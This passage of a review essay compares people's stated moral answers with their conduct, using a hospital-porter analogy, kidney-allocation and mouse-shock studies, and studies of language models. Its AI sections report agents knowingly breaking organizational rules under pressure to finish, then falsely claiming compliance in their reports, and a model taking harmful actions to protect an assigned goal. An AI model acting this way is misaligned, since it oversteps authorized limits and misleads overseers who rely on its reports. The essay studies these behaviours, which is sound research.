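Their system also ignores effort when it records violations. An agent violates an obligation if the required result doesn't occur within a set number of steps, so a farmer who spends all of those steps trying to reach the cleaner and pay him commits the same violation as a farmer who never tries. This helps explain why the learner wrongly inferred that this hard-to-satisfy norm didn't exist.

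Compliance can be more informative than violation, because the same learner also looks for people acting against their own interests. An agent that walks past ripe apples in a neighbor's territory gives up a reward, and a norm against taking them would explain why. A farmer who chases the cleaner also gives up time he could have spent eating. An observer who recorded attempts as well as results could count that chase as evidence for the norm.

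### What AI agents knew before they broke a rule

A camera can't show whether the porter had norm A in mind when he pushed past. With AI agents, researchers can check what information was on the screen and what the agent wrote before it acted. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unfinished-Bench* for 12 openly available language models working in simulated organizations.

Each task is a norm conflict in which the agent can't both complete the work and follow a rule. A user asks the agent to do ordinary office work, such as paying out a research grant, and then leaves. A rule in an internal document forbids part of it, for example because the payment still needs a second signature. Agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs on average when the instructions told them to keep going until the work was done and the software sent them back to it if they stopped. Without this pressure, the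 average was 32.2%.

Few of these violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations under pressure, the full rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used any tool for the work itself. The agent may not have taken in what was on the screen, so Lee and colleagues also had another language model read a sample of transcripts. In 87 of 98 violations, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting.

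The agents usually gave reasons as well. The table shows how often each reason appeared in a sample of 178 violations, including some where the user had stated the rule directly. Many agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The opening instruction to finish the task | 42% |
| A later reminder to keep going | 37% |
| An exception to the rule applies | 30% |
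| The tool allows it | 23% |
| The person who could approve it is away | 20% |
| The tool would block a wrong action | 20% |
| The harm would be small | 19% |

Most of the violations look like deliberate choices. In 75% of them, the agent had weighed the conflict in writing. But some agents that knew the rule may have misjudged whether it applied. Lee and colleagues designed the tasks so that no exceptions applied, yet 30% of the violators claimed one. Another 20% wrongly assumed that the tools would stop them if they went too far. The model that read the transcripts also classified 37 of the 178 violations as tests or accidents.

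Knowing a rule doesn't determine how much weight an agent gives it. When the user stated the same rule in the request instead of leaving it in a document, agents under pressure broke it in only 8.5% of runs. They seem to have given more weight to a rule from the user. A learner that watched them in only one setting would badly misjudge how much weight they give to a rule about, say, missing signatures.

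### Can stated reasons be trusted?

For each of the 178 violations, the reasons can be checked against a run in which the same model did the same task without the pressure to finish and kept the rule. The user's goal was the same in both runs, so it can't by itself explain why the agent broke the rule in only one. The obvious difference is the pressure to finish, although chance may have played a part, since each agent did each task only once under each condition. Agents mentioned the opening instruction or the reminders at most about half as often as the user's goal.

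A stated reason can therefore be sincere and still omit a factor that decided the outcome. A robot that accepted "the user's goal" as the full explanation would conclude that this agent always puts the user's goal above the rule, and would be wrong about how the agent behaves under less pressure. Similarly, a porter may explain a push by saying the sample was urgent, without mentioning that a manager had just told him to hurry.

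Explanations given afterward can be even less reliable. In 60 of the 178 violations, about a third, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. The rate varied widely between models, from 12 of 20 cases for one to none of 10 for another. Lee and colleagues conclude that an agent's report alone can miss a violation. Their findings about reasons also have a weakness, since they rely on one language model's reading of another's transcripts. Two readings of 21 transcripts agreed 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the question, but both came from the same model and may share its mistakes.

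People also have reasons to adjust their explanations. The porter may want to call the push an accident if the patient complains, or a decision if the sample saves someone's life. The hospital would do better to ask him before he knows how things turned out, and to ask about facts as well as motives, because it can check "I didn't see her" against the layout of the corridor but can't check "I would never do that on purpose" that way.

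A stated reason also implies a prediction that can be tested. If the porter says he pushed past because the sample was urgent, we would expect him to wait when he carries a routine one. If he pushes past then too, urgency wasn't the whole reason, even if he sincerely believes it was.

### What would settle the matter

To classify a push, the hospital needs a record of what the porter knew, how he responds when he has a chance to revise, and what he does when the same case comes up again. The table shows what each would look like under the four explanations of the push.

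| Explanation | What he knew | When he sees the footage | When the same case recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | He saw the patient and knew the time | He stands by the push | He pushes past again, but waits with a routine sample |
| Error | He didn't see her, or misjudged the time | He says he would have waited | He pushes past until someone corrects the cause |
| Noise | He knew everything relevant | He says he should have waited | He usually waits |
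| No norm applied | He saw the patient | He says staff have right of way there | He pushes past again, even with a routine sample |

No column is enough alone. Repetition quickly separates noise from everything else. If random lapses make the porter push past one slow patient in ten, he will push past at least four out of five in only about one in 2,000 series of five. But a slow clock would also make him push past every time, and only the record of what he knew would show that the clock was the cause. Letting him revise his choice separates a trade-off from an error, unless he is tired, eager to please or afraid of blame. A settled bias could still look like a trade-off in all three columns, and the hospital would need a normative assumption to call it a mistake.

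Each study so far supplies part of this. Nielsen and Rehbeck, and Herweg and colleagues, let people revise their choices but had little evidence of what they had understood when they first chose. Lee and colleagues recorded what the agents had seen and written, but did not let them take back a violation and ran each case only once per condition. Researchers could easily repeat those cases, because they can restart a simulated office from exactly the same state with an agent that remembers nothing. The porter remembers the last patient he pushed and what people said about it, so the hospital can only compare days that are roughly alike.

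## Do answers to dilemmas match conduct?

The hospital can't replay a day in the corridor, but it can ask the porter the same question repeatedly, so it can easily check whether his answers are stable. Checking whether a priority he states for the corridor also holds in the emergency department takes more work, and checking whether he does what he says with a real patient in front of him is harder still. He could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, he might say every week that he would wait, but push past every time.

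### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers the participants who gave at least 300 answers (19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second).

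Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often, so it runs from 50% to 100%. Stability was at least 99% when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney. It was 90% for the one choice that divided participants in the first study and 86% to 88% for the three that divided them in the second. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated question.

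Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these percentages suggest. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, the probability that their answers on two occasions differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. If the porter is like these participants, a robot that asks him the same difficult question on Monday and Friday will get conflicting answers about a quarter of the time.

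Accidental selections explain little of this. In the second study, a confirmation window appeared after each choice, and people changed fewer than 2% of their repeated choices. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual ones.

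The closeness of the choice explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then calculated how far apart those weights placed the two patients. Answers were less stable when the gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.43 for the three divisive choices.

The Boltzmann model predicts this pattern even for someone whose weights never change, since mistakes are most common when choices are close. Changed answers to close questions are therefore weak evidence that his priorities have changed. They are still a problem for the robot because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the answers that are most useful for finding the point where a person switches from one option to the other are also the least stable.

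### Noise or a change of mind

To see whether the weights themselves had changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two of the same person's sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. But 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so even a simulated respondent who followed a strict ranking of the features without error reached only 89%. More than half of the apparent change therefore came from the method.

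Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, which suggests that participants resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled each other. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were therefore less precise.

In a larger, later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave people up to five sessions of kidney choices, now with eight features per patient. They analysed the 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

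The models fitted to a person's sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). Fixed weights with independent noise wouldn't produce this trend, so some people's priorities probably did shift within two weeks. But the correlation is weak, and these shifts don't explain most of the instability.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues then split participants at the median by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, and the fitted importance of each feature changed a lot from session to session. This pattern could still be noise, since someone with fixed weights who answers erratically will also produce a different fitted model each time.

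The move toward fewer features has two plausible explanations. Suppose the porter first considers how frail the patient is, how late the sample is and who is asleep nearby, but by the fifth session considers only the lateness. The robot should learn from his early answers if he is tired of the questions, but from his late ones if he has worked out what matters to him. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these cases by choices alone and also need people's reasons.

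Unstable respondents are harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, the models' errors for the unstable group also became more frequent as the number of questions since training increased.

Both studies may underestimate instability in the general population, because they included only people who kept coming back. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger study, only 132 finished all five sessions. Neither study shows how much people's answers change over months or years.

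### One ranking or many

A porter who answers the same question the same way every week may still rank the norms differently in another ward. *ScenicRules* tests how widely one ranking applies, using a public dataset of 92 traffic scenes. Each scene has several possible paths for a self-driving car, and people had compared pairs of paths and judged which was better.

The benchmark's default ranking puts rules against collisions and other immediate dangers first, followed by rules about keeping to the road, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car's behavior predictable, and precautions against possible future risks. Its designers wrote the ranking without fitting it to the dataset, and it agreed with people's preferences in 80.9% of comparisons. Two statistical models trained on such preferences reached 79.1% and 82.3%.

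The people who judged the paths also disagreed with each other. The typical annotator matched the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the fixed ranking predicted that preference almost as well as a member of the group did. *ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining disagreement to this variety in human judgment. But a ranking could in principle exceed 84% and even match the group every time, because the group has one overall preference for each pair of paths.

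Rankings fitted to each scene did exceed 84% agreement. The procedure kept the collision rules at the top and reordered the other four groups separately for each scene. Agreement rose to 85% when it could swap only neighboring groups and to 86% when it could swap any two, and a search through every possible order found nothing better. Some of this gain would appear even if people used one ranking everywhere, because the best of the 24 possible orders of four groups will usually fit a few judgments better than an order chosen in advance. Testing the rankings on comparisons not used to fit them would show how much of the gain is real.

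One scene suggests why a single ranking fails. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default ranking favors changing lanes to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, so the fitted ranking for that scene places predictability above clearance. *ScenicRules* suggests that responsibility may matter here, since the pedestrians had approached the car. If so, people may have the same priorities in every scene, and the clearance rule doesn't distinguish between the car closing a gap and someone else closing it.

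The same confusion could arise in the corridor. A porter who seems to rank A below B near the lifts may not count it as pushing when a patient backs into his trolley. Before giving the robot a separate ranking for every ward, the hospital should check whether a better description of norm A would make one ranking fit every ward. Separate rankings would also leave the robot without guidance in a ward where nobody had collected judgments.

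Even a ranking that fits people's choices well may not be the one they use. When *ScenicRules* changed how the car decides which vehicles count as in front, to the left or to the right, the rulebook's preferred path changed in 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251. Agreement with people rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%. The two versions give different reasons for preferring a path, and people's choices barely favor either version.

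These results support starting with a single ranking that puts safety first, and adding exceptions where they are needed to fit the data. The annotators judged paths on a screen and did not have to drive.

Changing the setting of a dilemma can even reverse an effect. Earlier studies used runaway-trolley dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting one die, and found that moral judgments depend on the role of the person who acts. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, put the same structure into a more familiar setting and found the opposite effect of role. A hospital that wants to know about conduct in its corridor should therefore ask about dilemmas set there rather than trolley dilemmas.

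### Six mice and a button

To compare what people say with what they do, researchers need a dilemma that participants believe is real. The victims can't be people, because they would have to consent, and harming volunteers is a different dilemma. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice instead.

In the experiment, 192 students each entered a laboratory at Ghent University and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the choice and said whether they would press the button.

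Students who only read the description were twice as likely to say they would leave the button alone as students in the laboratory were to do so. The written answers therefore overstated people's reluctance to cause harm directly. If porters differ in the same way, a robot that learns from their answers will wait for patients longer than the porters do.

All the students had also rated the options in ten written trolley-type dilemmas. Those who favored minimizing total harm were more likely to say they would press the button. In the laboratory, students' ratings didn't predict whether they pressed it, but did predict how much doubt and discomfort they felt.

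These results describe two kinds of mismatch, and the second would be worse for the robot. If every porter says he would wait five minutes longer than he really does, the hospital can subtract five minutes from each answer. Subtracting a fixed amount won't work if the porters who say they would wait longest aren't the ones who do.

The evidence for the second kind is weaker. As Evans and Brandt pointed out in a commentary, finding a link in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it could have been due to chance. With 275 students in total, the test had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and called the study "far from conclusive".

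Bostyn and Roets still defend their main conclusion. The laboratory group was large enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one among students who only read the description. But the estimate of that link comes from just 83 people, so the true link may be weaker and harder to detect. In another commentary, Plunkett and Greene combined each student's ratings of the two options into one score and found a borderline link with behavior. Bostyn and Roets object that this score treats two separate attitudes as opposite ends of one scale.

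The timing may also have weakened the link. Students in the laboratory had rated the written dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, while the others rated them immediately before reading about the mice. Since people change some of their answers to hard kidney choices within days, older ratings should predict less than fresh ones, even if people act as they say they will. Each student also either faced the mouse dilemma in the laboratory or read about it, but not both, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have acted differently from how they said they would.

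Disbelief doesn't seem to explain the results. Bostyn and colleagues asked students how sure they had been that the shocks were fake, and excluding the most skeptical students changed nothing important.

Other studies suggest that real conduct doesn't always differ from hypothetical answers in the same moral direction. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and others in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. The students with the mice, by contrast, more often chose the option with less total harm when the choice was real, so a general rule such as "people are less kind than they say" wouldn't fit both results.

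*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes another comparison, in which Gold and others let people decide whether one orphan or five would lose donated meals. More people intervened than said they would in a standard trolley story. But the victims were orphans in the real choice and men on a railway track in the story, so the difference may have nothing to do with whether the choice was real.

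### Why researchers invent conflicts for language models

A language model that helps someone format a spreadsheet can be honest, helpful and polite at once, so even millions of such conversations won't reveal which of these it would put first if they conflicted. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a priority becomes observable only when values compete.

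Ordinary conversations can still supply the list of values. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with the Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had three language models write a user request for each pair that brings its two values into conflict. In one example, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

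Many of the first requests were too mild to force a choice, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues added two versions of each, in which the user already leans toward one of the values. After they removed failed attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

They then gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored or opposed each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the models' responses diverged substantially. The models also differed consistently by company. The Claude models gave more priority to ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini to emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models to efficiency.

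Some of the divergence seems to come from gaps in the rules that companies write for their models. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues sampled scenarios on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, graders found that all five had fallen short of OpenAI's published rules in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% in a random sample. On closer reading, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other or could be interpreted in several ways. However, the graders were language models too, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

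The method is better at finding conflicts than at measuring a stable priority. The study covered fewer than 3% of the approximately 5.5 million possible pairs in a list of 3,307 values, and it tested most of the covered pairs with a single story in three versions. The method can show that two models resolve the same request differently, but it provides much less evidence about whether one model would resolve a conflict between the same two values the same way in another story.

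### From a questionnaire to a conflict

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used fewer values and more settings. Their ten broad values came from a well-known psychological theory and included security, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). They formed 12 opposing pairs from these values and placed each pair in a public, a professional and a personal story. They also varied the wording, role and pressure, which gave 1,440 questions for each of ten models.

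Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the conflicts with its answers to a standard questionnaire of 40 short descriptions, such as one of a person who wants everyone to have equal opportunities. Benevolence and tradition rose in the conflicts relative to the questionnaire for all ten models. Power and conformity fell for nine, and universalism fell for eight. They conclude that models express broad ideals in the abstract and more pragmatic priorities in concrete situations.

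The comparison doesn't justify that conclusion, because the questionnaire contains no conflicts between values. A model can approve of equality, security and tradition together, just as the porter can keep both norms on a clear morning. So a difference between the two profiles doesn't show that a model reversed a priority when the case became concrete. A closer test would ask the model which of two values matters more in general, then give it a story in which the same two values conflict.

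The variations within the stories reveal more about context. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told a model to argue for or against a value, or to take the side of someone in the story, its responses moved in the requested direction for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. This shows mainly that the models follow instructions. A model that argues for privacy because it was assigned the role of a civil-rights activist reveals as little about its own priorities as a porter who has to defend waiting in a debate. The models also gave less priority to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals when they had to make a binding choice with high stakes and little time.

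### The same conflict in different formats

Replying to a user is a form of conduct for a chatbot. A model that can send emails or delete files also acts through those tools, and its answers about an action may not match what it does.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this with one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in 94 conflicts where the model could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. The experiments kept the conflicts the same but varied how the model had to respond or how much it had to find out for itself. The table shows how often the model chose the harmful option.

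| What the model had to do | Harmful option |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Act by choosing one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Work in a mailbox, with the messages open and the harmful action pointed out | 45.3% |
| Work in a mailbox, with the messages open but nothing pointed out | 25.4% |
| Work in a mailbox and find the messages itself | 2.8% |

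Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that this model usually puts avoiding harm above its goal, but the third row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The rate of harmful actions is lowest in the last row, mostly because the model rarely reached a decision. In 84% of those runs, it neither took the harmful action nor declined it. It took the harmful action in about one in six of the remaining runs.

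Similarly, a question about the corridor that offers the porter only "wait" or "push past" leaves out other options, such as calling a colleague or taking the stairs. If he rarely pushes past anyone, he may rank A above B, or he may be good at avoiding the choice.

Changing the presentation affected the model's overall refusal rate more than the order of the conflicts. When Jaipersaud and Creager added a story to a bare two-option question, the model shifted toward refusing by a roughly constant amount. The conflicts in which it was least likely to refuse tended to stay the same, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two orderings. A correction can partly repair this kind of mismatch.

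The model was also consistent within a single conversation. It chose the harmful tool 98% of the time after an answer in favor of the harmful option, and only about 3% of the time after an answer against it. This held even when the researchers had inserted the answer. So a model can act on what it has just said and still act differently when nobody asks it first. Asking the porter for his view just before he sets off could have the same effect, making his behavior that day a poor guide to what he does when nobody asks.

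### In defense of asking

Supporters of dilemma queries can accept most of this evidence and still prefer questions. Researchers had to repeat questions exactly to learn that people change 10% to 20% of their answers to hard kidney choices. Nobody has a comparable figure for pushes in corridors, where no two days are the same, and people might be even less consistent there.

A robot that has measured how unstable a person's answers are can also plan for that instability. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once may be enough when people have clear preferences, but recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high. If the porter gives his usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers differs from it only about 5% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a regression in which instability rises with the difficulty of a choice and the number of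 features a person considers, so the robot can predict which answers to check.

The remedy for inconsistent answers still depends on their cause. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues note that some methods give recent answers more weight, which suits a real change of mind, while others make the learner less sensitive to random errors. If the porter's answers changed only because he was tired, giving the recent ones more weight would teach the robot the priorities he expresses when tired.

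Supporters can add that mistakes on the closest questions matter little by the respondent's own standards. If the porter considers a push as bad as 10 minutes of lateness, then waiting through an 11-minute delay is only one minute of lateness worse than pushing. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the people affected, such as the patient who gets pushed, may care a great deal even when the decision-maker is indifferent.

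Ordinary behavior depends on context too. The AI office agents that Lee and colleagues studied broke a rule far more often when it was in a document than when the user stated it. Similarly, a porter might push past patients only when a certain manager is on duty. If the robot watched him only on that manager's shifts, it would learn a priority that doesn't match his behavior on other shifts. A badly worded question would mislead it in the same way.

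It also isn't obvious that conduct should take priority over answers when they disagree. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang argue in another commentary on the mouse experiment that hypothetical dilemmas help explain how people judge others, whether or not they predict what people do. A hospital may care more about how patients and staff will judge its robot than about how porters behave in a hurry. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn himself calls research on hypothetical judgment "still crucial" to the field. If the porter says he would wait and then pushes, his answer may be the better guide to what he thinks is right.

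### Matching words with actions

To find out how well answers predict conduct, researchers would need the same people to face the same conflicts in words and in action. The mouse experiment used the same conflict in both versions but different people for each. Jaipersaud and Creager kept both the conflicts and the subject the same, but their only subject was one language model.

The researchers would have to repeat both versions with porters, because a porter's responses vary, which limits how often any two of them can agree. Suppose a porter says he would wait 86% of the time when asked about a particular delay, and does wait 86% of the time when he faces it. His answer and his action will then agree only 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of the time, even though the two rates are identical. Researchers who asked once, watched once and found 76% agreement might report a difference between what porters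 say and what they do that doesn't exist.

The conflicts should also vary in size, so that researchers can estimate how long each porter says he would wait and how long he actually waits. The table shows three possible results for porters who say they would wait 10, 15 and 20 minutes.

| How long they actually wait | What it would mean | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 15 and 20 minutes | Answers match conduct | Use the answers as they are |
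| 5, 10 and 15 minutes | Everyone overstates by the same amount | Subtract five minutes if it wants the robot to act as porters do |
| 15, 5 and 10 minutes | Answers don't show who waits longest | Treat the answers only as views about what porters should do |

The stakes in the two versions must also match. Bostyn and Roets think taking away a benefit, such as a donated meal, may not feel the same as causing pain, so a game played for money might not predict what a porter does in a corridor. Half the porters should answer first and half should act first, because a porter who has just said he would wait may wait only to keep his word.
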